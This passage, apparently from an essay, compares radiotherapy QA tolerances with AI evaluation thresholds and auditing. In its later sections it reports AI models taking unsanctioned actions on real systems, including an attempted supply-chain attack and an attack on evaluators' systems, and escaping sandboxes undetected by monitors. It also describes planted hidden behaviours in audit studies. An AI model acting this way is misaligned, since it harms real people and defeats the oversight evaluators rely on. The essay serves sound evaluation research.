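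Some judges also give the same conversation different scores on repeated runs. When the researchers had each judge score the same conversation five times, Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's varied considerably. If a judge gives a conversation a 6 and later a 7, the elicitation rate changes even though the conversation is the same. A more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate, since it can make the same mistake every time.

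A cut-off that once separated good outputs from bad ones could also become too lenient for a newer model that is better at impressing AI graders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, writes that the model seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

Gupta and colleagues also repeated each of 50 scenarios five times, and separately made small changes to ten scenarios. In both experiments, scenarios with a high or low average score gave consistent results, while those in the middle could score high or low. This is the best evidence here on slopes, and it suggests that many of the worst scenarios are flat, meaning the model misbehaves whatever the details. In the invented example, a severe case with a slope of zero would have a γ of 8 and fail at every displacement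 tolerance.

That makes the criterion look better than it did in the example. It would excuse cases where a model behaves very badly once and well in a slightly different version of the scenario. Their average scores fall in the middle of the range, where Bloom's results were least stable. Such a model is dangerous mainly to users who encounter the bad version, and a second test might not reproduce the failure.

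The researchers varied several other settings while testing four Claude models for self-preference. They used Kendall's W to measure how consistent the models' ranking was across settings, where 1 means the ranking never changes and 0 means there is no agreement. It was 0.66 when they changed the number of example conversations, 0.63 when they changed conversation length, and 0.38 when they changed how much the evaluating model reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly every configuration, but the order of the other three changed considerably. These figures are imprecise because they cover only four models, and the 0.38 could be due to chance.

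### The same model with a different test setup

The software around a model can affect its score more than any of these cut-offs. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games with no instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, now runs some models in two ways. With the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. With a "provider adapter", the model also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves, and the software condenses long conversations instead of losing them.

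ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for a model released before GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

GPT-6 Astra would meet a 90% limit at every effort level with the adapter and at none with the standard setup. The effort level also has a large effect in the standard setup but almost none with the adapter, so an evaluator who tested only with the adapter could wrongly conclude that effort is unimportant.

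The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard setup (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The ranking of models also depends on the setup. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%, but ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 97.72%, behind GPT-6.2 at 100%. The 97.72% presumably also comes from an adapted setup, since it is far above Fable 5.2's standard score.

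The same gap appeared with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes using that model with the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed conversations. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with both features on.

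This evidence relates to tolerances only by analogy. The nearest parallel in radiotherapy is the program that gave a much lower pass rate than two others because it didn't interpolate between stored points. The doses were the same, and only the analysis was at fault. The ARC-AGI-3 adapter, however, changes what the model can remember while it plays, so the two scores arguably describe different systems, and both could be correct.

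OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures the model together with its technical setup. The Decoder accepts this but points out that ARC-AGI-3 is meant to isolate the model's own performance, and ARC Prize says its standard setup keeps comparisons between companies fair. ARC Prize now reports both results, clearly labeled, because they measure different things. A researcher comparing models under the same conditions needs the standard score. The adapter score is more useful to a company that will run GPT-6.2 Astra with retained reasoning, but if the company's software discards the reasoning after each step, the standard score of 70.3% is probably the better guide.

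## Choosing tolerances and limits from evidence

People can choose limits such as a 90% pass rate or a cut-off of 7 on a judge's scale in at least three ways. Experts can agree on a figure, a clinic or developer can measure how much results vary when nothing is wrong, or researchers can introduce known faults and look for the limit that best separates faulty cases from good ones.

### Limits set by agreement

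Miften and colleagues recommend "universal" limits for IMRT checks. At 3%/2 mm, with global normalisation and a 10% inclusion threshold, the tolerance limit is a pass rate of 95% and the action limit is 90%. A plan that scores 88% should therefore go ahead only if the physicist finds that the failing points are where the error doesn't matter clinically.

The group based these figures on published results and its members' clinical experience. The earlier recommendations it reviewed varied widely. Some researchers proposed a point tolerance of 5%/3 mm after analysing about 850 films. Others kept 3%/3 mm and recommended a pass rate of at least 95% for most plans, but only 88% for head and neck plans. Errors do no less harm in head and neck plans, so the limit is presumably lower because those plans are harder to deliver.

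Miften and colleagues say that universal action limits should ideally be based on treatment outcomes, as the limits for the strength of a machine's beam are. They have no outcome evidence for gamma pass rates, and Nelms, Zhen and Tomé found that pass rates were poor predictors of the dose a patient's organs receive. So we don't know whether a 90% pass rate separates safe plans from harmful ones.

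An agreed limit still lets hospitals compare results, and it stops each one from setting a limit that its own plans easily meet. It also has to be practical. Price, Veltchev and colleagues (2019), in *The Feasibility of Clinical Implementation of AAPM TG-218 IMRT Measurement-Based Tolerance Limit*, reanalysed the plans of 100 past patients at one cancer centre. At 3%/2 mm, 12% of the plans missed the tolerance limit and 3% missed the action limit. At 3%/3 mm, the figures were 2% and 0%.

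If a hospital sees 1,300 new patients a year and treats 70% of them with this kind of radiotherapy, about 27 plans a year would fall below the action limit. Since 37% of checks took place the night before treatment, roughly one patient a month would start late. A hospital can probably manage that, but the calculation doesn't show how many harmful plans the limit would catch.

AI researchers also choose thresholds by judgement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures how models misbehave after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples. It describes its scoring thresholds as design choices and warns that a rate calculated with a single pair of thresholds can reflect both real differences between models and the effect of the thresholds.

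Researchers can at least fix their cut-offs before they see the results. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) did this for models that other researchers had trained to have a hidden behaviour. A model qualified for the experiment only if it showed the behaviour in more than 50% of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it. Its rate also had to exceed the original model's by more than 20 percentage points, even at the low end of the 95% confidence interval. Both cut-offs were arbitrary, but the researchers couldn't quietly change them after learning which models had failed.

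### Limits from normal variation

A hospital can also calculate limits from its own results. Miften and colleagues borrow a method from factories, the control chart, which shows whether a new result fits the usual pattern. The physicist collects pass rates from about 20 plans during a stable period and calculates

$$\text{tolerance limit} = \bar{x} - 2.660 \times \overline{mR}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean pass rate and $\overline{mR}$ is the mean moving range, the average difference between one result and the next, ignoring the sign. If three plans in a row score 97%, 95% and 98%, the differences are 2 and 3 and the mean moving range is 2.5. For normally distributed results, the factor of 2.660 puts the limit about three standard deviations below the mean.

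The action limit uses the standard deviation $\sigma$ and the target $T$, which is 100% for a pass rate:

$$\text{action limit} = T - \frac{6}{2}\sqrt{\sigma^2 + (\bar{x} - T)^2}$$

The factor of 6 reflects a balance between false alarms and missed problems, and Miften and colleagues say that further research may refine it.

In their first example, 20 plans have a mean pass rate of 96.66%, a standard deviation of 1.739 and a mean moving range of 1.905. The tolerance limit is 96.66 − 2.660 × 1.905, or 91.6%. The mean is 3.34 points below the target, so the square root comes to 3.77, and the action limit is 100 − 3 × 3.77, or 88.7%. Their second example comes from a different treatment technique and detector:

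| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pass rate | 96.66% | 95.92% |
| Standard deviation | 1.739 | 3.388 |
| Mean moving range | 1.905 | 3.642 |
| Tolerance limit | 91.6% | 86.2% |
| Action limit | 88.7% | 84.1% |

The means differ by less than one point, but the limits differ by about five because the second process is noisier. A plan that scores 87% is below the action limit in the first example and within the normal range in the second. A hospital that sets up its phantom carelessly would therefore get looser limits.

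A constant fault also loosens the action limit. If every plan scored exactly 94%, the tolerance limit would be 94% and the action limit would be 82%. Using the hospital's own mean as the target would tighten the action limit, but the fault would then count as normal.

Miften and colleagues recommend fixing the process if a hospital's action limit is significantly below the universal 90%. Its physicists should look for the causes, follow standard procedures more strictly and perhaps get more training. They should also remove systematic errors before calculating any limits. The universal limit thus serves as a check on the local one. However, Miften and colleagues don't say how far below 90% is "significantly" below. Also, if a hospital's tolerance limit is lower than its action limit, they allow it to lower the action limit by raising the factor of 6.

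Sawapabmongkon, Changkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing log file-based patient-specific QA for VMAT plans*, used these formulas on 40 plans, which they checked with four systems. At 3%/2 mm, the results were:

| System | Mean pass rate | Tolerance limit | Action limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octavius 4D | 99.2% | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| MobiusFX | 98.6% | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| Portal dosimetry | 98.8% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
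| ArcCHECK | 97.9% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

All four action limits are above the universal 90%, so this hospital has reason to be stricter than that. The limits also depend on the system, so a pass rate of 94% would be normal on ArcCHECK but below the action limit on the other three. At 2%/2 mm, the tolerance limits fell to between 81% and 93%, so a hospital that tightens its point tolerance and then recalculates its limits loses some of the added strictness.

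Tight limits don't prove that a system is good at finding faults, because a system that can't register a fault gives equally steady results when the fault is present. Octavius 4D has the tightest limits here, but in the lung study described earlier, a version with about half as many detectors was one of the weakest at finding small leaf errors. MobiusFX calculates the delivered dose from the positions that the treatment machine records. Sawapabmongkon and colleagues warn that these records can be wrong if a part connecting a leaf to its motor comes loose, and that they don't include the strength of the beam.

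### Running a model against itself

For a language model, the equivalent is to compare two independent sets of answers from the same unchanged model, where any difference is noise. Kaplan (2026) calls this a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, and cites earlier work in which the same version of a model disagreed with itself 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

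Some of this noise remains even with the randomness setting at zero, when the model should always choose its most likely next token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers asked one model 1,000 times to tell them about Richard Feynman and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

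The cause was the server's load, which affects how many users' requests the server processes together in a batch. The size of the batch changes the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because the computer rounds after each addition, a different order gives a slightly different total, which is occasionally enough to change the most likely token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of processors can also change a model's answers, especially in models that reason at length before answering.

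When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of the new code took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Thinking Machines criticizes engineers who loosen the tolerance on a failing test because the discrepancies are small, and Miften and colleagues give hospitals similar advice.

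But an evaluator shouldn't always remove the noise. If customers will use the model with randomness turned on, a test without it shows only one of the many answers they might get.

Noise is larger for agents, because an early difference can change the rest of a task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems. The best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the agent and settings. One agent's scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. Setting the randomness to zero didn't reliably reduce the spread. If a developer reports an improvement of two or three points from a single run, it may therefore be due to chance.

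A total score can also stay steady across runs while the results of individual cases change. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one coding agent, with a mean score of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. Of the 32 test cases, 15 passed an automatic check in all five runs, one failed in all five, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

A limit three standard deviations below that mean would be about 64.5. A new version that scored 66 would look normal even if it had started to fail one of the 15 cases that had always passed. Such a failure would be worth investigating separately, although five passes are weak evidence of reliability, because a case that the agent passes 87% of the time has about a 50% chance of passing all five runs.

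Limits for language models also appear to be specific to the model they were set on. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed rules on GPT-4o-mini for raising an alarm when a model's performance drifts during a long conversation, then tested them unchanged on two other models. One rule, which adds up small deviations until they reach a threshold, detected the drift in 6 of 18 conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold rule detected it in 11 and 16, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without planned drift.

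The researchers had trouble defining normal behaviour because performance began to decline at the first turn, which left no period before the decline from which to calculate a limit. A hospital would have the same problem if its planning software had been wrong since installation. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for agents that keep learning after release.

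Like the comparison of a quantised copy with its original, a null test doesn't show whether the original behaviour was acceptable.

### Limits from seeded errors

Seeded errors give direct evidence about what a limit catches, because researchers can test every possible pass-rate limit on the same good and faulty plans. Raising the limit flags more of the faulty plans but also more of the good ones, so detection sensitivity rises and specificity falls. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting detection sensitivity against the share of good plans wrongly flagged. The AUC used in earlier sections is the area under this curve.

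The researcher still has to choose a point on the curve. One common rule is to choose the limit with the highest Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. Suppose a limit of 97% has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, while a limit of 93% has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. Youden's J is 0.60 for the first and 0.65 for the second, so the rule gives 93%. If 10 of a hospital's next 1,000 plans are faulty, the 97% limit catches nine of them with about 300 false alarms, and the 93% limit catches seven with about 50. Whether catching two more faulty plans justifies about 250 extra investigations depends on how dangerous the faults are, which Youden's J doesn't include.

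Miften and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which Carlone and colleagues took 17 prostate plans and made four faulty copies of each. They moved the collimator leaves by random amounts, with a different standard deviation for each copy. For three of those error sizes, the best limits were:

| Standard deviation of the leaf errors | Best limit at 3%/3 mm | Best limit at 2%/2 mm |
|---|---|---|
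| 3 mm | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| 2 mm | 96.5% | 84.6% |
| 1 mm | 98.2% | 89.2% |

The best limit at 3%/3 mm rises from 92.9% to 98.2% as the error shrinks, so a hospital can't choose a limit from such data until it decides how small an error it needs to find. Detection was almost perfect for the largest errors, but below 2 mm both sensitivity and specificity fell, so even the best limit missed faulty plans or flagged good ones. These limits apply only to the detector tested.

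Seeded errors can lead to nearly the same limit as normal variation among good plans. *Investigation of error detection capabilities of phantom, EPID and MLC log file* tested three checking methods on 30 seeded errors at 3%/3 mm. For one detector, the ROC curve gave a limit of 96.9%, and taking two standard deviations below the mean for good plans gave 96.8%. With either limit, the detector caught 18 of the 30 errors and raised one false alarm. The hospital could have set the limit from good plans alone, but it needed the seeded errors to learn that the detector missed 12 of them.

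The best criterion can also depend on how serious an error has to be before it matters. Sánchez-Artuñedo, Navarro-Palomas and colleagues (2025), in *Determining optimal transit dosimetry gamma parameter values*, studied a system that checks each treatment with an image of the radiation leaving the patient's body. They made 22 erroneous plans with five kinds of fault, including leaf errors, a plan meant for another patient, and treatment at the wrong point in the breathing cycle. They then compared 14 criteria, using seven point tolerances with both global and local normalisation. These are some of the AUCs for separating plans in which the tumour's average dose changed by more than a given amount from the rest:

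| Criterion | Change above 5% | Change above 10% | Change above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%/3 mm, global | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 10%/1 mm, global | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 10%/1 mm, local | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

Sánchez-Artuñedo and colleagues recommend using both a global 3%/3 mm criterion for small deviations and a global 10%/1 mm criterion, with a pass-rate limit of 96% to 97%, for errors that threaten the patient's safety. The 3%/3 mm criterion is worse at distinguishing the largest errors, probably because moderate ones also lower its pass rate. A 10% dose tolerance lets more of these moderate errors pass, while the 1 mm distance tolerance prevents very large errors from passing where the dose changes steeply. Where the dose changes by 10% per millimetre, the largest dose error that can pass is 14% at 10%/1 mm but 32% at 10%/3 mm. Their choice of 3%/3 mm for smaller errors is less convincing,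 since 10%/1 mm with local normalisation had a higher AUC.

One faulty plan, with a 1.5 mm error in the leaf openings, had a pass rate of 99.4% at 10%/1 mm with global normalisation and 73.6% with local. With the usual 95% limit for these tests, the plan passes the global test and clearly fails the local one. Leaf errors of this kind changed the tumour's average dose by less than 7%, so the global pass is correct if the purpose is to find dose changes above 10%, but a miss if the purpose is to find faulty leaves.

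The AUC of 1.00 is probably optimistic. It comes from only 22 plans based on a handful of patients, and the researchers compared calculated images, which have no detector noise. Some errors also barely affected the images. The system couldn't detect when a lung treatment planned for breathing out was delivered while the patient breathed freely.

### Models with planted behaviours

AI researchers do something similar when they train a model to misbehave in a known way and see whether an auditor can identify the behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden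 behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best of the extra tools. That tool used another model to write varied passages of text, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format.

The training method made a large difference to how often audits succeeded. Some models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and others from example conversations. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% of audits of the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. A developer who tested an auditing tool only on the easiest group would greatly overestimate how well it works.

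No tool was best for every behaviour. When the agent could read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, it detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17. But it detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60, partly because it relied on the transcripts instead of exploring for itself.

These success rates measure sensitivity, not specificity. An agent can name nine behaviours that a model doesn't have and still succeed with the tenth guess. Before using such an agent to decide whether to release a model, a developer would also need to know how often it reports serious faults in models that have none.

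Kaplan seeded faults of different sizes, much as Carlone and colleagues did, by fine-tuning two small models on medical advice and varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. Another model judged their answers to questions on topics such as accepting human oversight and refusing harmful requests. The test could detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the tested model rather than the judge, so adding questions would improve precision more than finding a better judge.

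One of the models could reason before it answered. With reasoning on, its behaviour looked the same as that of a model trained only on correct advice until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. An evaluator who tested only with reasoning on could pass a model that would misbehave if a customer later turned reasoning off to save money. Kaplan recommends testing both ways. The change was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour, so an overall score across many kinds would also have missed it.

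Researchers also need to confirm that the planted fault is present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* found that only seven of the 13 AuditBench models it tested met its two criteria. If a model rarely shows its planted behaviour, an auditor's failure to find it may be weak evidence about the auditor's ability. This doesn't overturn AuditBench's detection rates, which come mainly from versions built on a larger model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all of those versions showed their planted behaviour more often than the original model without that training.

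### Whether seeded faults resemble natural ones

Radiotherapy experiments often use leaf errors, partly because researchers can easily write them into a plan file. But among the seven real cases that Nelms, Chan and colleagues collected, the causes included faulty settings and models in the planning software. A limit that works well for leaf errors may not catch these faults.

Leaf errors of the same size can affect the dose very differently. Sánchez-Artuñedo and colleagues cite research in which random errors of 1 mm changed a summary measure of the dose by about 0.2%, while systematic errors of 1 mm changed the dose by 2% to 9%. A hospital that sets its limit using random 1 mm errors may be tuning it to detect errors that barely change the dose.

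They chose their own test faults from a published analysis of what can go wrong in radiotherapy. One fault copied the fatal accident described earlier, in which the leaves stayed wide open. Choosing faults from such an analysis is better than choosing them for convenience, although all of these faults were still simulated.

With language models, it isn't even clear whether planted faults are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that they may be easier, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and recognisable part of a model, while natural faults might be more spread out. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found evidence for both possibilities. ("Model organism" is the usual term for a model with a planted behaviour.)

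In a set of 19 such models, some training methods left obvious traces of the planted behaviour in the model's internal activity, which would make an auditor's job easier. But training had also damaged some of the models' general abilities, which made one auditing tool, the logit lens, less effective. The logit lens translates a model's internal activity into words, and it worked better on models that scored higher on a general knowledge test (rank correlation 0.76).

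Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model organism still chats, reasons and answers questions like the original. They also made models with faults that a medical model might pick up by itself, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman.

Developers could also try their tests on older versions of their own models that turned out to have real faults. There would be fewer of these versions, and they would include only the kinds of fault that somebody had already found.

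## Keeping rare and serious failures visible

A pass rate doesn't show where the failures are or how bad they are, even if researchers have tuned its limit with seeded errors. Miften and colleagues therefore advise physicists to look at the gamma map, which shows the gamma index at every point, whenever a plan's pass rate is below 100%. They also recommend checking the maximum gamma and the percentage of points above 1.5. At 3%/2 mm, a gamma of 1.5 can mean a dose error of 4.5% in a flat region or a displacement of 3 mm on a steep edge.

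Suppose two plans both have a pass rate of 95%. In the first, the failing points have gamma values between 1 and 1.1 and are scattered across the film. In the second, a fifth of the failing points exceed 1.5 and lie side by side in the high-dose region. The share of all points above 1.5 is 0% for the first plan and 1% for the second, and the gamma map shows the cluster. The maximum gamma is less reliable, since one faulty detector or a scratch on the film can determine it.

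The gamma map still can't show an error if the search finds a close enough match nearby. With the 4 mm strip of excess dose described earlier, every point passed when the plan was the reference, so a physicist following this advice would have no reason to look further. A plain map of dose differences would show the strip. Miften and colleagues recommend reviewing dose differences directly when pass rates are systematically low, but the strip is a reason to review them when pass rates are high too.

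They also want a separate result for each anatomical structure, partly because Nelms and colleagues found errors concentrated in the tumour. Suppose 300 of 10,000 points are in the tumour, and 150 of those fail along with 50 points elsewhere. The overall pass rate is 98%, but the tumour's is 50%. A phantom has no organs, so the software first has to use the measurements to reconstruct the dose inside the patient.

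### Errors that cancel out

To save time, some physicists aim every beam straight down at a flat detector and analyse the sum of the doses. Suppose two beams should deliver the same dose at one point on the detector, but one delivers 10% too much and the other 10% too little. The sum is correct, so the point passes. In the patient, the beams come from different directions and cross in some places but not others, so the errors don't cancel everywhere. Miften and colleagues advise against this method.

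They prefer to deliver the beams from their real angles. Errors can still cancel at a point in the phantom, but then they would probably also cancel at a similar point in the patient. They recommend measuring each beam separately if the detector can't accurately measure beams from the side.

Separate results for each beam can also miss errors, as they did with the flat diode array in the detector comparison. An error can be small in each beam but add up across the beams.

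AI evaluators do something similar when they average repeated runs. Suppose a customer-support agent should refund 100, and in five runs it refunds 100, 100, 100, 0 and 200. The average refund is right, but two of the five refunds are wrong. Behaviour scores can't be negative, so they can't cancel out, but averaging them still hides failures. Nine runs that score 0 and one that scores 10 average 1, which is within a behaviour tolerance of 1 point.

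Adding beams at least gives the total dose the patient receives, whereas a customer gets only one of the agent's runs. The evaluator should therefore grade each run before combining the results, and report the worst run and the share that fail.

### Results by severity

For a language model, the severity of a possible failure can take the place of the anatomical structure. The evaluator puts each test case in a class before running it, then reports each class separately, as in this invented example:

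| Severity class | Cases | Failures | Pass rate | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as a rude tone | 800 | 32 | 96% | 5.3% |
| Serious, such as wrong medical advice | 150 | 3 | 98% | 5.1% |
| Prohibited, such as deleting files without permission | 50 | 0 | 100% | 5.8% |

The overall pass rate of 96.5% doesn't show the three serious failures. The last column gives the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the results. This rate is highest for prohibited actions, even though the model never took one, because 50 cases are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in 20. An evaluator who samples typical requests will probably get the fewest cases in the class where the most are needed. A routine request can also lead to a severe failure, so the grader should be able to move a case to a more severe class after seeing the output.

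Evaluators should also report the behaviour score and the displacement separately. In an earlier example, an output scored 6 out of 10 on the original prompt, but its gamma was 0.71 because the model did well on a paraphrase half a displacement tolerance away. Someone who sees only the 0.71 can't distinguish this case from one with a gamma of 0.71 on the original prompt. Reporting both the 6 and the displacement shows that the model failed badly and that the failure depends on the wording.

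For prohibited actions, the criterion should allow no displacement. Gamma is then the original output's behaviour score divided by the behaviour tolerance. Neighbouring prompts are still useful as extra tests that the model has to pass. It fails if it deletes files without permission in response to any of ten paraphrases.

A person should read the worst cases, because a score contains little information about what happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

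That is a pass rate of 79%, but the figure leaves out the model's attempt at a supply-chain attack (tampering with software or services that other people rely on). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the model's reasoning and repeated the test in simulation. It found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated.

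People can read only the cases that a search finds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan selected, and found no other incident as severe. Nobody can read that many transcripts, so the result depends on how often Claude misses an incident.

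### When one failure is enough

A pass-rate limit is a compensatory rule, meaning that good results can make up for bad ones. The model in the severity table would therefore meet a 95% limit despite its three serious failures. Under a blocking rule, a single severe failure prevents acceptance.

Miften and colleagues recommend that a hospital not use a plan measured with both film and an ionisation chamber if the chamber's error is above 3% or the film's pass rate is below 90%. Under this rule, a 4% chamber error rules out the plan even if the film's pass rate is 99%.

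The disadvantage of a blocking rule is that false alarms also block acceptance. Suppose a test suite has 300 cases, and the grader wrongly reports a severe failure for 1% of good outputs. If a model never fails, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

so the rule would reject a faultless model 95% of the time. To reduce this to 5%, the grader could raise a false alarm in only about one case in 5,850.

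A second grader would help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. If each has a 1% false-alarm rate and the rule requires both to object, the chance of wrongly rejecting the model falls to about 3%. But if each catches 90% of real failures, the rule catches only 81%. Two graders built on similar models may also make the same mistakes.

It would be better to let an alarm pause the release until a person has read the output. A suite of 300 cases would produce three false alarms on average, few enough for a person to read. Rerunning the case is not an adequate substitute, because a model that fails on that prompt one time in 20 has a 60% chance of passing all of ten more runs.

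UK AISI repeatedly adjusted its automated cheating monitor to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples that people had identified. The institute treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some cases. It describes the starkest case separately. A cybersecurity test was accidentally impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

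### What a clean result can rule out

A model can pass every case in a suite and still fail too often in use. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 clean cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If one of the 300 fails, the bound rises to about 1.6% (roughly 4.7/$n$ for $n$ cases). Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases, and at that rate a service with a million conversations a day could have up to 100 failures daily.

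The cases also have to be independent and representative of real use. Sixty requests in five wordings each are not 300 independent cases, because a model that handles one wording of a request safely is more likely to handle the others safely. If real users ask about things the suite leaves out, the bound doesn't apply to those requests.

The formula also assumes that the grader notices every failure. If it catches only a fraction $s$ of them, the bound becomes about $3/(sn)$, so the bound doubles when the grader catches half the failures. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

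凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, describes a test in which researchers asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can do. A monitor watched the models' actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models, so the monitor caught at most 55% of Mythos's attempts. If a grader caught failures at the same rate, 300 cases with no detected failures would give an upper bound on the failure rate of at least 1.8%, instead of 1%.

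The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to attempt an escape. Undetected escapes make up about 16% of all runs. The 45% figure is the relevant one for judging the monitor, because the 16% figure also depends on how often the model attempts an escape.

### Succeeding every time

When failures are common enough to measure, an evaluator can report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all $k$ attempts at the same task. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced this measure in *τ-bench*, a benchmark that gives an agent a company's rules and access to its database, while another language model plays the customer. A program then compares the final state of the database with the correct one.

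If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. The evaluator averages this over the tasks. With six successes in eight attempts, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 54%.

Pass^k can distinguish between agents that have the same average success rate. Suppose one agent always succeeds at half its tasks and always fails at the rest, while another has a 50% chance of success on every task. Both succeed in half their attempts, but pass^8, the chance of succeeding at a task in all eight attempts, is 50% for the first and 0.4% for the second. A company could use the first agent for the tasks it always gets right, but it couldn't rely on the second for any task.

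In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded at fewer than half the tasks in *τ-bench*, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was under 25%. Those scores are out of date, but researchers still use the benchmark to measure reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) considers it well suited to measuring consistency and how errors accumulate over a long conversation.

Pass^8 counts all failures equally, so booking the wrong seat lowers it as much as giving a stranger someone else's refund. Evaluators should therefore report it separately for each severity class. It also isn't practical for very rare failures. An agent that fails once in 10,000 attempts has a pass^8 of 99.9%, and an evaluator would need thousands of attempts to distinguish it from an agent that never fails.

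### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a much smaller test. They estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's output will show the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording only whether the prompt caused a failure. A prompt with a probability of 0.1% will usually look safe in a single run, but the estimate shows that failure is possible.

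The highest probabilities matter most, and they grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants. They estimate the constants from the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend the curve to larger numbers of prompts.

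Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. The value of $-\ln Q$ has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. If it falls by a quarter again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the forecast is:

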